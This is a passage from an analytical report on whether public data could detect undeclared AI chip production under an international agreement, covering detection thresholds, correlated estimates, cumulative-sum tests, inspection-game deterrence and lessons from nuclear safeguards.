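| HBM through CoAsia | Unknown | CoAsia's revenue | SemiAnalysis | About a month |
| Smuggled Nvidia chips | 290,000–1.6 million H100e | None in production data | Reporters and prosecutors | Weeks to about a year |

The longest delay between smuggling and public disclosure was in the Supermicro case. Prosecutors say $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, but their indictment did not become public until 2026. The *Financial Times* was much faster, reporting in July 2025 that smugglers had moved more than $1 billion of chips since April.

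All the known sizes are well below the thresholds for the 2025 component balances, which were about 4 million H100e for memory and 5 million for packaging, so it is unsurprising that worldwide totals gave no first warning. But this is a weak test of the thresholds, since Epoch AI published its balance only after the events. Evidence about specific items exposed the hidden supply: a card that TechInsights could open, servers that Nvidia could count, or a deal that someone was willing to describe. Aggregate figures were more useful for estimating the size of a supply once outsiders knew about it.

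None of the cases involves a hidden production line. The closest is a transfer of chipmaking equipment that industry sources described to CSIS. Two Chinese companies, SiEn and Pensun, bought American machines after telling the sellers they would use them only to make older kinds of chips. Some of the machines were never used, and in late 2024 and early 2025 they went to SMIC's most advanced plant, along with equipment from a Huawei plant. An outsider tracking sales would have placed these machines in the wrong factories until people in the industry disclosed the move.

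The cases are also a biased sample, because they include only supply that somebody discovered. Cheats who sold no chips, used few people or stopped early are less likely to appear. The recorded delays before discovery probably understate the typical delay, because supply that is still secret has no discovery date. SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei was still getting networking chips and server processors from TSMC through shell companies in 2025, with the processors made on the more advanced 5-nanometre process. If so, the exposure of the Ascend dies in 2024 did not end the hidden supply.

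## Can more sources, more time or a simpler rule lower the threshold?

If an outsider's estimate could miss 4 million hidden H100e, the obvious ways to do better are to collect more estimates, wait for more data, or press for an agreement that is easier to check.

### More sources

Averaging several estimates reduces error only if the estimates make different mistakes. Statisticians measure the overlap with a correlation, ρ (rho). At ρ = 0, one estimate's error gives no clue to the others, and at ρ = 1 they are all wrong in the same way. For n equally good estimates, each with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of their average is:

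σ × √((1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n)

Suppose an outsider has four proxies for chip output, each with a 90% interval of ±20%. If their errors are independent, averaging them narrows the interval to ±10%. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, it narrows only to about ±16%. The detection threshold equals the interval's full width. For 2025 sales of 13 million H100e, that is 5.2 million with one proxy, 4.1 million with four correlated proxies and 2.6 million with four independent ones. Adding more proxies with the same correlation hardly helps, because the interval never gets narrower than ±14%. Even with fully independent proxies, the outsider would need nearly 1,300 of them to reliably detect the 145,000 H100e that could repeat Grok 4's training run in 100 days.

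Public estimates are correlated partly because analysts use one another's work. Epoch AI's model uses packaging capacities from TrendForce and SemiWiki, yet Epoch AI also lists TrendForce among its independent checks. Epoch AI also relies partly on SemiAnalysis figures to estimate prices for Nvidia's chips, the quarterly pattern for Amazon's chips and volumes for Huawei's chips. If SemiAnalysis tends to overestimate, all three estimates could be wrong together.

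Company statements are another shared source. To estimate the HBM market in a given quarter, Epoch AI divides either SK Hynix's or Micron's HBM revenue by that company's market share. Both calculations use market shares from Counterpoint Research, so they are not fully independent. Epoch AI then checks the results against the annual totals that Micron gave investors, $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025. Its quarterly figures add up to $18.4 billion and $35.1 billion. Because the method is designed to match Micron's totals, the close match is little evidence that those totals are right.

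Different methods can give similar estimates because they use the same data. Epoch AI forecast Amazon's chip production for the first quarter of 2026 using a regression, an average growth rate and a comparison with Amazon's planned investment, and all three gave about 390,000 chips. But the first two used the same four quarterly figures for 2025. Epoch AI had produced those figures by assuming steady growth of 11–22% a quarter, so the regression was almost bound to show steady growth too.

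Outsiders can't measure ρ by checking how closely analysts agree. Two estimates with intervals of ±20% would typically differ by about 17% if they were independent and by about 5% if ρ were 0.9. Epoch AI puts Google's use of CoWoS in 2025 at 81,000 wafers, and Global Semi Research, one of the outside sources Epoch checks its figures against, puts it at about 80,000. They may agree because both are very accurate or because both relied on the same reports.

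A poor source can therefore be more useful than a good one if its errors are less correlated with those of the existing estimate. A second ±20% estimate whose errors correlate with the first's at ρ = 0.8 would narrow the interval only to ±19%. An independent ±40% estimate, given a fifth of the weight, would narrow it to ±18%. Customs records may be such a source. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, which is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This comparison doesn't depend on estimates of chip prices, but it would miss chips that never crossed a border.

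### Why the components have to match

Hidden chips need wafers, packaging and memory in fixed proportions, so diverting B300s would raise all three residuals at once, by amounts that match. This helps the outsider, because most of the outsider's own mistakes would not have that effect. A wrong wafer price, for example, changes only the logic balance.

The memory that Chinese companies stockpiled in late 2024 would have failed this test as evidence of hidden chips. The four US designers left about $2.65 billion of HBM unclaimed that quarter, enough for about 610,000 B300s. Packaging that many would take about 42,000 CoWoS wafers, but Epoch AI estimates that the four used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS capacity, which left only about 2,000. Even if they had used 10% less than that, the remaining capacity would have covered less than a third of the memory. An outsider could have concluded that most of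 the memory was in storage or had gone to packaging lines outside TSMC.

Combining the balances lowers the threshold only modestly. For 2025, the threshold was 4.1 million H100e using the memory balance alone and 5.2 million using the packaging balance alone. If the outsider weights the two correctly, the combined threshold is about 3.2 million when their errors are independent and 3.9 million when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. The logic balance is so imprecise that adding it makes almost no difference. Like the separate balances, the combination can't expose a false packaging yield.

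### More time

If a maker hides the same number of chips every quarter, the hidden total grows in proportion to the number of quarters, while the total random error grows only with the square root of that number. Systematic error grows as fast as the hidden total, so waiting doesn't help against it.

Suppose the invented maker declares 250,000 chips a quarter. The outsider's estimate has a random error of 25,000 chips and a systematic error of 12,500 (each one standard deviation). At the usual 5% false-alarm rate and 95% detection probability, the thresholds are:

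| Quarters of data | Detectable diversion per quarter | Share of declared output | Total hidden by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92,000 | 37% | 92,000 |
| 4 | 58,000 | 23% | 233,000 |
| 16 | 46,000 | 18% | 736,000 |

With unlimited data, the smallest detectable diversion would still be about 41,000 chips a quarter. The last column matters more for an agreement that aims to keep hidden stocks small. After four years, the outsider can detect a slower diversion, but by then the cheat has accumulated eight times as many chips as the smallest diversion detectable in the first quarter.

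Epoch AI also trusts its annual totals more than its quarterly ones, because the quarterly figures depend on additional guesses about how long manufacturing takes, when companies built up their stocks, and how annual supply divides into quarters. Many errors in these guesses cancel within the year. For instance, Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia bought 30% of the HBM in its year-end stock in the third quarter of 2025 and 70% in the fourth. If the true split was 50–50, about $285 million of that memory belongs in the third quarter instead of the fourth. That is most of the $340 million left unclaimed in the fourth quarter, but it doesn't change the annual total. Some errors remain at the start and end of the year. Nvidia's accounts close in late January, so its year-end stock includes some components that it used after December.

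### Adding up small excesses

With a cumulative-sum test, an outsider doesn't have to choose in advance how many quarters to wait. Factories use this test to notice when a machine has drifted slightly out of adjustment, and it would work on chip declarations too. Each quarter, the outsider subtracts a fixed allowance from the residual and adds the result to a running sum, resetting the sum to zero if it falls below zero. The alarm goes off when the sum passes a set level.

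In this example, the random error is again 25,000 chips, there is no systematic error, and the maker hides 25,000 chips a quarter. The allowance is 12,500, half the diversion the outsider wants to catch, and the alarm level is 75,000.

| Quarter | Residual | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35,000 | 22,500 |
| 2 | −10,000 | 0 |
| 3 | 40,000 | 27,500 |
| 4 | 30,000 | 45,000 |
| 5 | 20,000 | 52,500 |
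| 6 | 38,000 | 78,000 (alarm) |

No single residual reaches 41,000, the alarm level for a single-quarter test with a 5% false-alarm rate. With these settings, the cumulative test would falsely flag an honest maker about once in 30 years and would catch this cheat after about six quarters on average. A single-quarter test with equally rare false alarms would take about twelve quarters.

Six quarters may still be too slow. If the undeclared chips are B300s, then after three quarters the cheater has the 58,000 it needs for a training run like Grok 4's.

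Systematic error can also make an honest maker fail the test. If the outsider's estimate is 12,500 chips too high every quarter, false alarms occur about once every four years. If it is 25,000 too high, an honest maker looks exactly like the cheat. The outsider could measure the usual residual during the first years of an agreement and test only for changes, but if the maker had cheated from the start, that residual would already include its undeclared chips.

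### The industry outgrows the error bar

Growth in AI computing capacity works against both remedies. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026) reports an Epoch AI estimate that capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. Epoch AI's October 2026 figure for growth in quarterly sales since 2024 is lower, at about 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts growth in newly installed computing power between 2024 and 2025 at 2.7-fold.

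A threshold that stays at 40% of output grows as fast as output does. The table projects both growth rates forward from 2025 sales of 13 million H100e. The figures after 2025 are illustrative, and the last column uses the slower rate.

| Year | Threshold at 3.3-fold growth | Threshold at 2.5-fold growth | 145,000 H100e as a share of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5.2 million | 5.2 million | 1.1% |
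| 2026 | 17 million | 13 million | 0.45% |
| 2027 | 57 million | 33 million | 0.18% |

To keep the threshold at 5.2 million H100e, outsiders would have to cut their percentage error by the same factor every year. Because independent errors shrink only with the square root of the number of sources, they would need about eleven times as many independent sources each year as the year before at the faster rate, or six times at the slower one.

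Growth also reduces the value of old data. If output rises 3.3-fold a year, the latest year accounts for about 70% of all the chips ever made, so an error in that year's estimate outweighs what outsiders have learned about earlier years. A test based on steady growth might also mistake a sudden jump for a discrepancy. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100e. The increase alone was about seven times the 145,000 needed for the Grok 4 run.

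### Cap, freeze or halt

An agreement could make undeclared production easier for outsiders to detect by limiting production as well as requiring makers to report it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would let its governing council cap the total number of AI chips made each year, so no state could build up enough manufacturing capacity to break out of the agreement quickly.

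A cap above current output gives a cheat more room to hide production. If the world declared 13 million H100e under a cap of 20 million, an outsider whose estimates had an error of ±20% could reliably detect a breach only when true output reached about 28 million, by which point makers could have hidden 15 million. The cap would also have to limit computing power rather than the number of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the number of TPUs Broadcom shipped rose by only about 65% in the quarter when their total computing power doubled.

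A freeze is a cap set at the current level. It removes the spare room, so the threshold returns to 5.2 million H100e, and it stops the threshold from growing. It would also end the mismatch between counts of wafers and counts of sales, which arises only when output is changing. Each new year of data would count as much as the last, which suits a cumulative test. But 5.2 million H100e is still 36 times what the Grok 4 run needs.

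A freeze on capacity might be easier to check than a freeze on output. The notes to the same draft treaty, *Article VI AI Chip Production Monitoring*, recommend tighter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips, because a chip is useful for only a few years while a plant can keep making new ones. The risk they describe is that a country joins, builds a supply chain and then withdraws. Outsiders could certainly notice an expansion like TSMC's in 2025, when reported CoWoS capacity nearly doubled, but they could easily miss a 10% expansion, because reports of capacity at the end of that year differ by more than that.

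Under a halt, expected output is zero, so a 20% error in estimating it adds no uncertainty. The outsider no longer has to subtract a large, uncertain number of legal chips from an even larger supply. One AI chip shown to have been made after the halt would prove a violation.

The benefit differs between components. Almost all HBM goes into AI chips, so HBM sales should fall close to zero, and the $250 million of memory needed for the Grok 4 run would no longer be a small share of a $35 billion market. Company statements might still be too vague to reveal it. According to Epoch AI, Micron has described one quarter's HBM revenue as "nearly $2 billion". Logic wafers would remain almost useless as evidence, because plants would go on making phone processors. Packaging lines could stand idle but intact, and TSMC's would need less than two days to package the chips for a Grok 4 run. Outsiders would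 therefore need evidence that the lines were off all the time, which an annual capacity figure can't provide.

Existing stocks of finished and unfinished chips would create doubt for months after a halt. In January 2026 Nvidia had $8.8 billion of unfinished products. If three-quarters of that was AI chips, at the full B300 production cost of about $7,840 each, it had about 840,000 of them, or 2.1 million H100e. The terms of a halt would have to specify whether Nvidia would be allowed to finish them. If it were, weeks of legal packaging and testing could hide illegal work. Finished stocks would also create doubt, because a chip that first appears in a data centre after the halt may have been made before it, and a teardown may not show its age.

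The draft treaty would halt production only where monitors can't track it, and Koopmanschap and Barten propose the same rule. They regard a complete halt as a worst case that good monitoring would make unlikely. Outsiders would find a partial halt harder to check than a complete one, because legal chip production, memory purchases and packaging would continue elsewhere.

### What better disclosure would be worth

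If production continues, better disclosure can lower the threshold more than extra analysis of the same data. For Amazon's Trainium2 chips, the interval from Epoch AI's data-centre model implies a threshold of about 108 hidden chips for every 100 declared. Using the total Amazon announced, with the 10% error Epoch AI allows for it, lowers the threshold to about 22.

That improvement would not protect an agreement against Amazon, which supplies the number and could misreport it. Published counts also need clear definitions. Epoch AI calculates from Cambricon's annual report that the company made about 25,000 units in 2024 and sold about 39,000. Epoch AI assumes the difference was small chips for other devices, but both totals cover all product lines, so some of the difference may have been older stock.

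Supplier disclosures are a better check on the chip designers, because a designer that cheated would need the supplier's help to falsify them. The table shows estimates of how far each disclosure would lower the 2025 thresholds if the supplier reported honestly.

| Added disclosure | Threshold before (H100e) | Threshold after (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS wafers that TSMC actually processed | 5.2 million | 4.1 million |
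| Packages per wafer and packaging yield for each chip | 5.2 million | 3.3 million |
| Both, with a remaining error of 1% (one standard deviation) | 5.2 million | 770,000 |
| Gigabytes of HBM sold by the three memory makers | 4.1 million | 1.8 million |

The memory figure is probably the most useful single addition, because outsiders would no longer need to estimate the average price per gigabyte. If their estimate is uncertain by 10%, and that error is independent of the others, removing it lowers the threshold from $7 billion to about $3 billion. If they already know the price to within 5%, the gain is much smaller, and the threshold falls only to about 3.7 million H100e.

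For packaging, a count of processed wafers would help more than the table shows, because it would also reveal when a maker used supposedly idle lines. The 1% in the third row is the accuracy that nuclear inspectors expect from a plutonium reprocessing plant. Even with 1% accuracy, a maker could hide enough chips for five Grok 4 runs, but the detection threshold would be below the million H100e that might upset the balance between two large rivals.

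Some of the necessary figures may already exist in private. According to Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation*, US policy on licensing H200 exports to China requires evidence that the sales won't reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. Scher and Thiergart suggest that firms document all transfers and storage of components along the supply chain, and that inspectors audit inventories and check plants' claimed capacity. If inspectors published the totals, outsiders could separate stored parts and idle production lines from the rest of the unexplained supply.

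None of these supplier figures would expose a false packaging yield, so inspectors would also have to count the failed packages.

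## Would public data deter a cheater?

A chipmaker might report all its chips, even if inspectors didn't count its scrap, if it feared that public estimates would expose hidden production. How strongly this would deter it depends on how likely an alarm is, how other states would respond, and how much the maker values the hidden chips.

### What an alarm proves

Suppose outsiders test 1,000 declarations, of which 50 are false. The test has a 5% false-alarm rate, and each false declaration hides enough chips to give a 50% chance of detection. The test flags 25 of the 50 false declarations and about 48 of the 950 true ones. An alarm therefore raises the chance that a declaration is false from 5% to about 34%. That is enough to justify questions or an inspection, but penalties based on an alarm alone would fall on innocent makers about two times in three.

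The result depends heavily on the starting figure for the chance of cheating. *Inspector Leadership*, a chapter on the theory of inspections, notes that inspected parties obey the rules in the vast majority of cases, so a low figure seems right, but 5% is only an assumption. After the same alarm, a government that started at 20% would arrive at 71%, and one that started at 1% would arrive at 9%. A rival and an ally could therefore disagree about whether to act even if they accepted the same estimate.

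A second alarm a year later would raise the chance of cheating from 34% to 84% if the two years' errors were independent, but would add almost nothing if the error were systematic. When no alarm goes off, the chance of cheating falls only from 5% to 2.7%.

Baker and colleagues list ways to respond to ambiguous findings, from least to most burdensome. The other parties could ask for an explanation, investigate the suspicious site or people more closely, demand more intrusive checks, or, in an emergency, demand that the suspect switch off its AI clusters during the investigation. They could also impose partial penalties, so that a state couldn't build up a large violation from a series of ambiguous ones. After an alarm about chip output, an obvious first step would be to ask for the scrap records.

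Doubts can last a long time even when inspectors have access. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, in 2021, 132 states had both a standard inspection agreement with the IAEA and the stronger Additional Protocol. For 60 of them, the agency was still evaluating whether they had any undeclared nuclear material or activities.

### When cheating doesn't pay

Game theorists study such conflicts as inspection games. Dresher analysed an early one at RAND in *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962). In it, an inspector may examine only a fixed number of items, for example from an assembly line under an agreement limiting military production, and the violator may tamper with the pool the inspector samples from. Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir report in *Inspection games* that researchers have since applied such games to auditing, insurance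 and environmental monitoring.

Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, derives a simple condition for deterrence. Compliance counts as zero, an undetected violation brings a gain, and a detected one brings a loss. Cheating doesn't pay when:

detection probability > gain ÷ (gain + loss)

If the detection probability is 10%, the loss from being caught has to be more than nine times the gain from cheating undetected to deter a cheater. At 50%, the loss only has to be larger than the gain, and at 90%, a loss of just over a ninth of the gain is enough.

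The table applies this to the packaging balance for 2025, whose detection threshold was 5.2 million H100e. The third column assumes a 5% prior chance that the maker is hiding the amount shown. The last column assumes that investigating a genuine alarm always proves the case.

| Hidden output (H100e) | Chance of an alarm | Chance of cheating after an alarm | Loss needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
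| 145,000 | 6% | 6% | 16 times the gain |
| 1 million | 16% | 14% | 5.4 times the gain |
| 2.6 million | 50% | 34% | Equal to the gain |
| 5.2 million | 95% | 50% | A nineteenth of the gain |

Investigations won't always confirm a genuine alarm. If they confirm only 60% of them, a 50% chance of an alarm becomes a 30% chance of being caught, and the loss has to be 2.3 times the gain to deter cheating. If nobody has the right to investigate, an alarm may lead only to a dispute about yields.

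False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a state that may be punished anyway has less reason to comply. In Avenhaus's model, the detection probability then has to exceed:

(gain + false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (gain + loss)

False alarms make little difference to deterrence if they lead only to a few questions. If every alarm brought the full penalty, however, an honest maker would face a 5% chance of it, and a maker hiding 145,000 H100e would face a 6% chance. Because the diversion adds only about one percentage point to the risk, the penalty would have to be about 90 times the gain to deter it.

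For a company, a rough calculation is possible. Suppose a company illegally sells $500 million of processor dies that cost $250 million to make, and the fine is twice the value of the sales, the maximum that TSMC reportedly faced over the dies that reached Huawei. The company makes $250 million if it escapes and loses $750 million if it is caught, so the sale loses money on average if the probability of detection is above 25%.

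A state's gain from cheating is much harder to estimate. It depends on how capable a model the hidden chips could train, how rivals could respond, and whether the state believes its rivals are cheating too. The loss depends on how other governments react. Baker and colleagues mention sanctions, export controls, the withdrawal of security guarantees, cyber or military attacks, and retaliatory violations. Most of these also hurt the states that carry them out, so a cheater may doubt that other governments would follow through. Deterrence also depends on the cheater's own estimate of the probability of detection, which may be far from the true one.

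Deterrence also depends on how soon a violation is detected. *Timely inspection and deterrence* defines a critical time, within which inspectors must detect a violation for the agreement to achieve its aims. If detection comes later, the cheater may suffer the penalty but keep the gain, so the penalty has to exceed the gain divided by the detection probability. Even with a 90% chance of detection, the penalty must then be at least 1.1 times the gain to deter cheating. Public data on chips arrive slowly. If outsiders wait for annual totals, they might test a year's output the following February, by which time chips finished in March could have completed three 100-day training runs.

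### A cheat who reads the estimates

The first argument against relying on public data is that anyone can study the methods. Epoch AI publishes its assumptions about prices, yields and delays, so a maker can repeat the calculation before hiding any chips and choose a quantity well below the threshold. Hiding 500,000 H100e, enough for three simultaneous training runs the size of Grok 4's, would raise the chance of an alarm under the packaging balance from 5% to only about 9%.

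A maker also knows how many chips it actually made, which the analysts don't. It can compare each past estimate with its real output and, if the estimates tend to be too low, hide the difference.

A cheater can also influence the estimates. A slightly misleading remark to investors about which chip model sold best would change the estimated number of chips, and intent to deceive would be hard to prove.

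Avenhaus describes a possible everyday case of adaptation, by fare-dodgers on Munich's public transport. His model predicted that fines would cover the cost of ticket inspectors, but in 1997 the city's treasurer complained that inspectors collected only about half of what they cost. One explanation Avenhaus offers is that habitual fare-dodgers often recognise the inspectors before they can check anyone.

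Baker and colleagues argue that a rational violator will take the route where detection is least likely, so a system that combines several checks is only about as strong as its weakest part. For declared chip plants, that part is probably the packaging yield, which none of the component balances can check.

Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some detection methods so that others can test them, and withholding the rest so that a violator can't prepare for everything. Independent analysts would find it difficult to keep methods secret, because readers have little reason to trust an accusation based on a secret calculation. Government agencies could do it more easily.

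Openness could also help deter cheating. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) finds that, under reasonable assumptions, announcing inspection procedures in advance leads the inspected party to comply. Avenhaus explains that if everyone complied, an inspector who disliked false alarms would be tempted to stop checking, which would make cheating attractive again. A credible promise to keep checking at a stated false-alarm rate removes that temptation. Epoch AI's published methods are only part of such a promise, because nobody has committed to a false-alarm rate or to any response when a declaration fails the test.

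### What a cheat can't control

A chip maker that knows how far off last year's estimate was can't be sure how far off next year's will be. Epoch AI's estimate was 15% too low for Nvidia's Blackwell chips but 8% too high for the older Hopper chips. Suppose a maker expected another 15% underestimate and left 15% of its output out of its declaration, but the estimate turned out to be 8% too high. The estimate would then be 27% above the declared figure. With the uncertainty interval typical of Nvidia's main chips, a gap of 18% is enough to raise an alarm.

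A maker could avoid this gamble by waiting for the estimate and then declaring a matching number. An agreement could prevent that by requiring makers to declare before analysts publish. Without that rule, a maker would still face later revisions to the estimate. Epoch AI, for example, raised its estimate of the computing power of Google's chips by 36% within three weeks of first publishing it. Outsiders can test an old declaration again whenever a supplier discloses something new or an analyst corrects a mistake.

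A cheater's figures also have to agree with other companies' records. To hide chips, Nvidia would need TSMC in Taiwan and at least one memory maker in South Korea or the United States to falsify their figures or stay silent, and each of those companies answers to its own auditors and government. This check would be much weaker in China if Huawei made its own dies and memory.

Disguising a chip by changing its design would involve even more people. A hardware expert interviewed by Baker and colleagues said that many of the manufacturer's employees would normally know about such a change, because several people have to approve it and software enforces those approvals. But a maker that secretly produced more of a declared model wouldn't need to change the design.

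Leaks and teardowns don't depend on how many chips are hidden. TechInsights needed only one of Huawei's cards to find a die made by TSMC. For leaks, the number of people who know matters more than the number of chips. If each person who knew of a diversion had a 1% chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others, 69 people would be enough for a 50% chance of exposure that year.

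The people who use the chips could also expose a secret project. Baker and colleagues found 287 contributors named in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4, not including staff at Microsoft, which supplied the computers. If each person independently had a 1% chance of exposing the project within a year, a project of that size would have a 94% chance of exposure. Assuming independence makes exposure look more likely, though. A state can choose a small, loyal group and keep it under surveillance, and Baker and colleagues expect AI to reduce the number of people such work requires.

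A check that a cheater can evade may still help by making evasion expensive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar, 2026) makes this argument about export controls. Suppose the gain and the loss in the deterrence condition are both worth 100, so that deterrence requires a detection probability above 50%. If evading the public checks costs the cheater 40, whether or not the evasion succeeds, a probability above 30% is enough.

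Evasion can also create new witnesses. Baker and colleagues give the example of a state that builds a data centre underwater to hide it from satellites. The state may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build there, and that company's employees could reveal the project. A chip company that falsely recorded working chips as scrap would similarly need someone to write the records and somewhere to put the chips.

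### What verification researchers claim

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sound the most confident. In their notes to the draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, they describe the AI chip supply chain as "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate". In calling it easy to monitor, they assume that monitors have access. They propose starting the monitoring with memory production, die fabrication and all later steps, including testing and server assembly. They also say that AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips by their large memory and specialised circuits. An inspector could see those differences by examining the chips, but an outsider couldn't see them in TSMC's revenue.

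The second half doesn't depend on inspectors, so it can also reassure outsiders somewhat. It is less reassuring when the suspect is a company that already runs a working chipmaking process.

MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, partly because the supply chain has only a few bottlenecks to secure. The tracking methods don't rely on public data either. Inspectors would visit data centres to count chips and install cameras, or the chips would exchange timed signals with several servers to confirm their location. MIRI adds that a well-resourced attacker could defeat the security of current chips and fake the signals.

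Baker and colleagues say that states could eventually build six largely independent layers of verification. The three technical layers are security features inside AI chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and the work of national intelligence agencies. Only the intelligence agencies can work without the inspected state's cooperation, and their findings are usually secret. Baker and colleagues class satellite images, open-source information, suppliers' statements and financial audits as supplements, meaning methods that cover too little or that a determined state could clearly get around.

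Harack and colleagues at Oxford also argue that every tool is imperfect and verifiers will often have to combine several. They think states can't yet verify rules about what data centres compute, but could after about five years of serious effort. That forecast depends on special hardware in the data centres and on cooperation from the states that own them.

Of these researchers, Avellar comes closest to relying on public data. She proposes that exporters search company filings for hidden links between a buyer and a banned organisation, and check whether the buyer's line of business fits its stated reason for wanting the chips. She treats the search for hidden owners as a screen before a sale, since it can't monitor what happens afterwards. The search might catch a front company used for smuggling, but not undeclared production.

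### The nuclear record

Nuclear safeguards show how states behave when inspectors watch some places more closely than others. From the early 1970s, non-nuclear states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty declared their nuclear material, and the IAEA concentrated on the sites they had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* finds no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under these safeguards. Instead, Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria built secret facilities, which the safeguards failed to reveal. The agency also missed weapons research in Yugoslavia and suspicious purchases by South Korea. None of these programmes had produced a weapon by the time it was discovered or abandoned.

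The cheats seem to have looked for the place where monitoring was weakest. Material accounts at declared sites were imprecise, but those sites had cameras and regular visits from inspectors, while secret sites had neither. Public data provide no equivalent of either. If better estimates made diversion from declared chip plants riskier, some cheats might turn to hidden production lines.

After Iraq came close to building a nuclear bomb, governments responded with the Additional Protocol, which lets International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visit many more places at 24 hours' notice. The protocol has no known major failure, but few states have tested it. In the only known case of a state apparently pursuing weapons under the protocol, inspectors found traces of uranium at three undeclared sites in Iran but could not learn exactly what had happened there. The agency often depends on tips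 from national intelligence services to know where to look.

North Korea built nuclear weapons even though inspectors had detected a violation early on. The first inspections revealed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had declared, but years of diplomacy failed to stop the programme. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty before building the weapons.

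Agreements can also hold with little verification if cheating offers little gain. The treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2002 to reduce their nuclear arsenals had no verification methods of its own. American intelligence agencies concluded that they couldn't confidently verify Russia's compliance once an older treaty's inspections ended, but expected Russia to comply anyway because a larger arsenal would be expensive to maintain. The same reasoning seems unlikely to apply to AI chips, which companies are competing to buy.

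The record may look better than it was, since nobody can count the programmes that stayed secret. They may well be few, because a state that builds a bomb to deter its enemies or gain prestige usually wants others to know. Of the ten states widely believed to have acquired nuclear weapons, only Israel and South Africa did not promptly say so. A state with hidden AI chips would have less reason to announce them. It could use them for its own research for years, and other countries might struggle to tell whether its progress came from the hidden chips or the declared ones.
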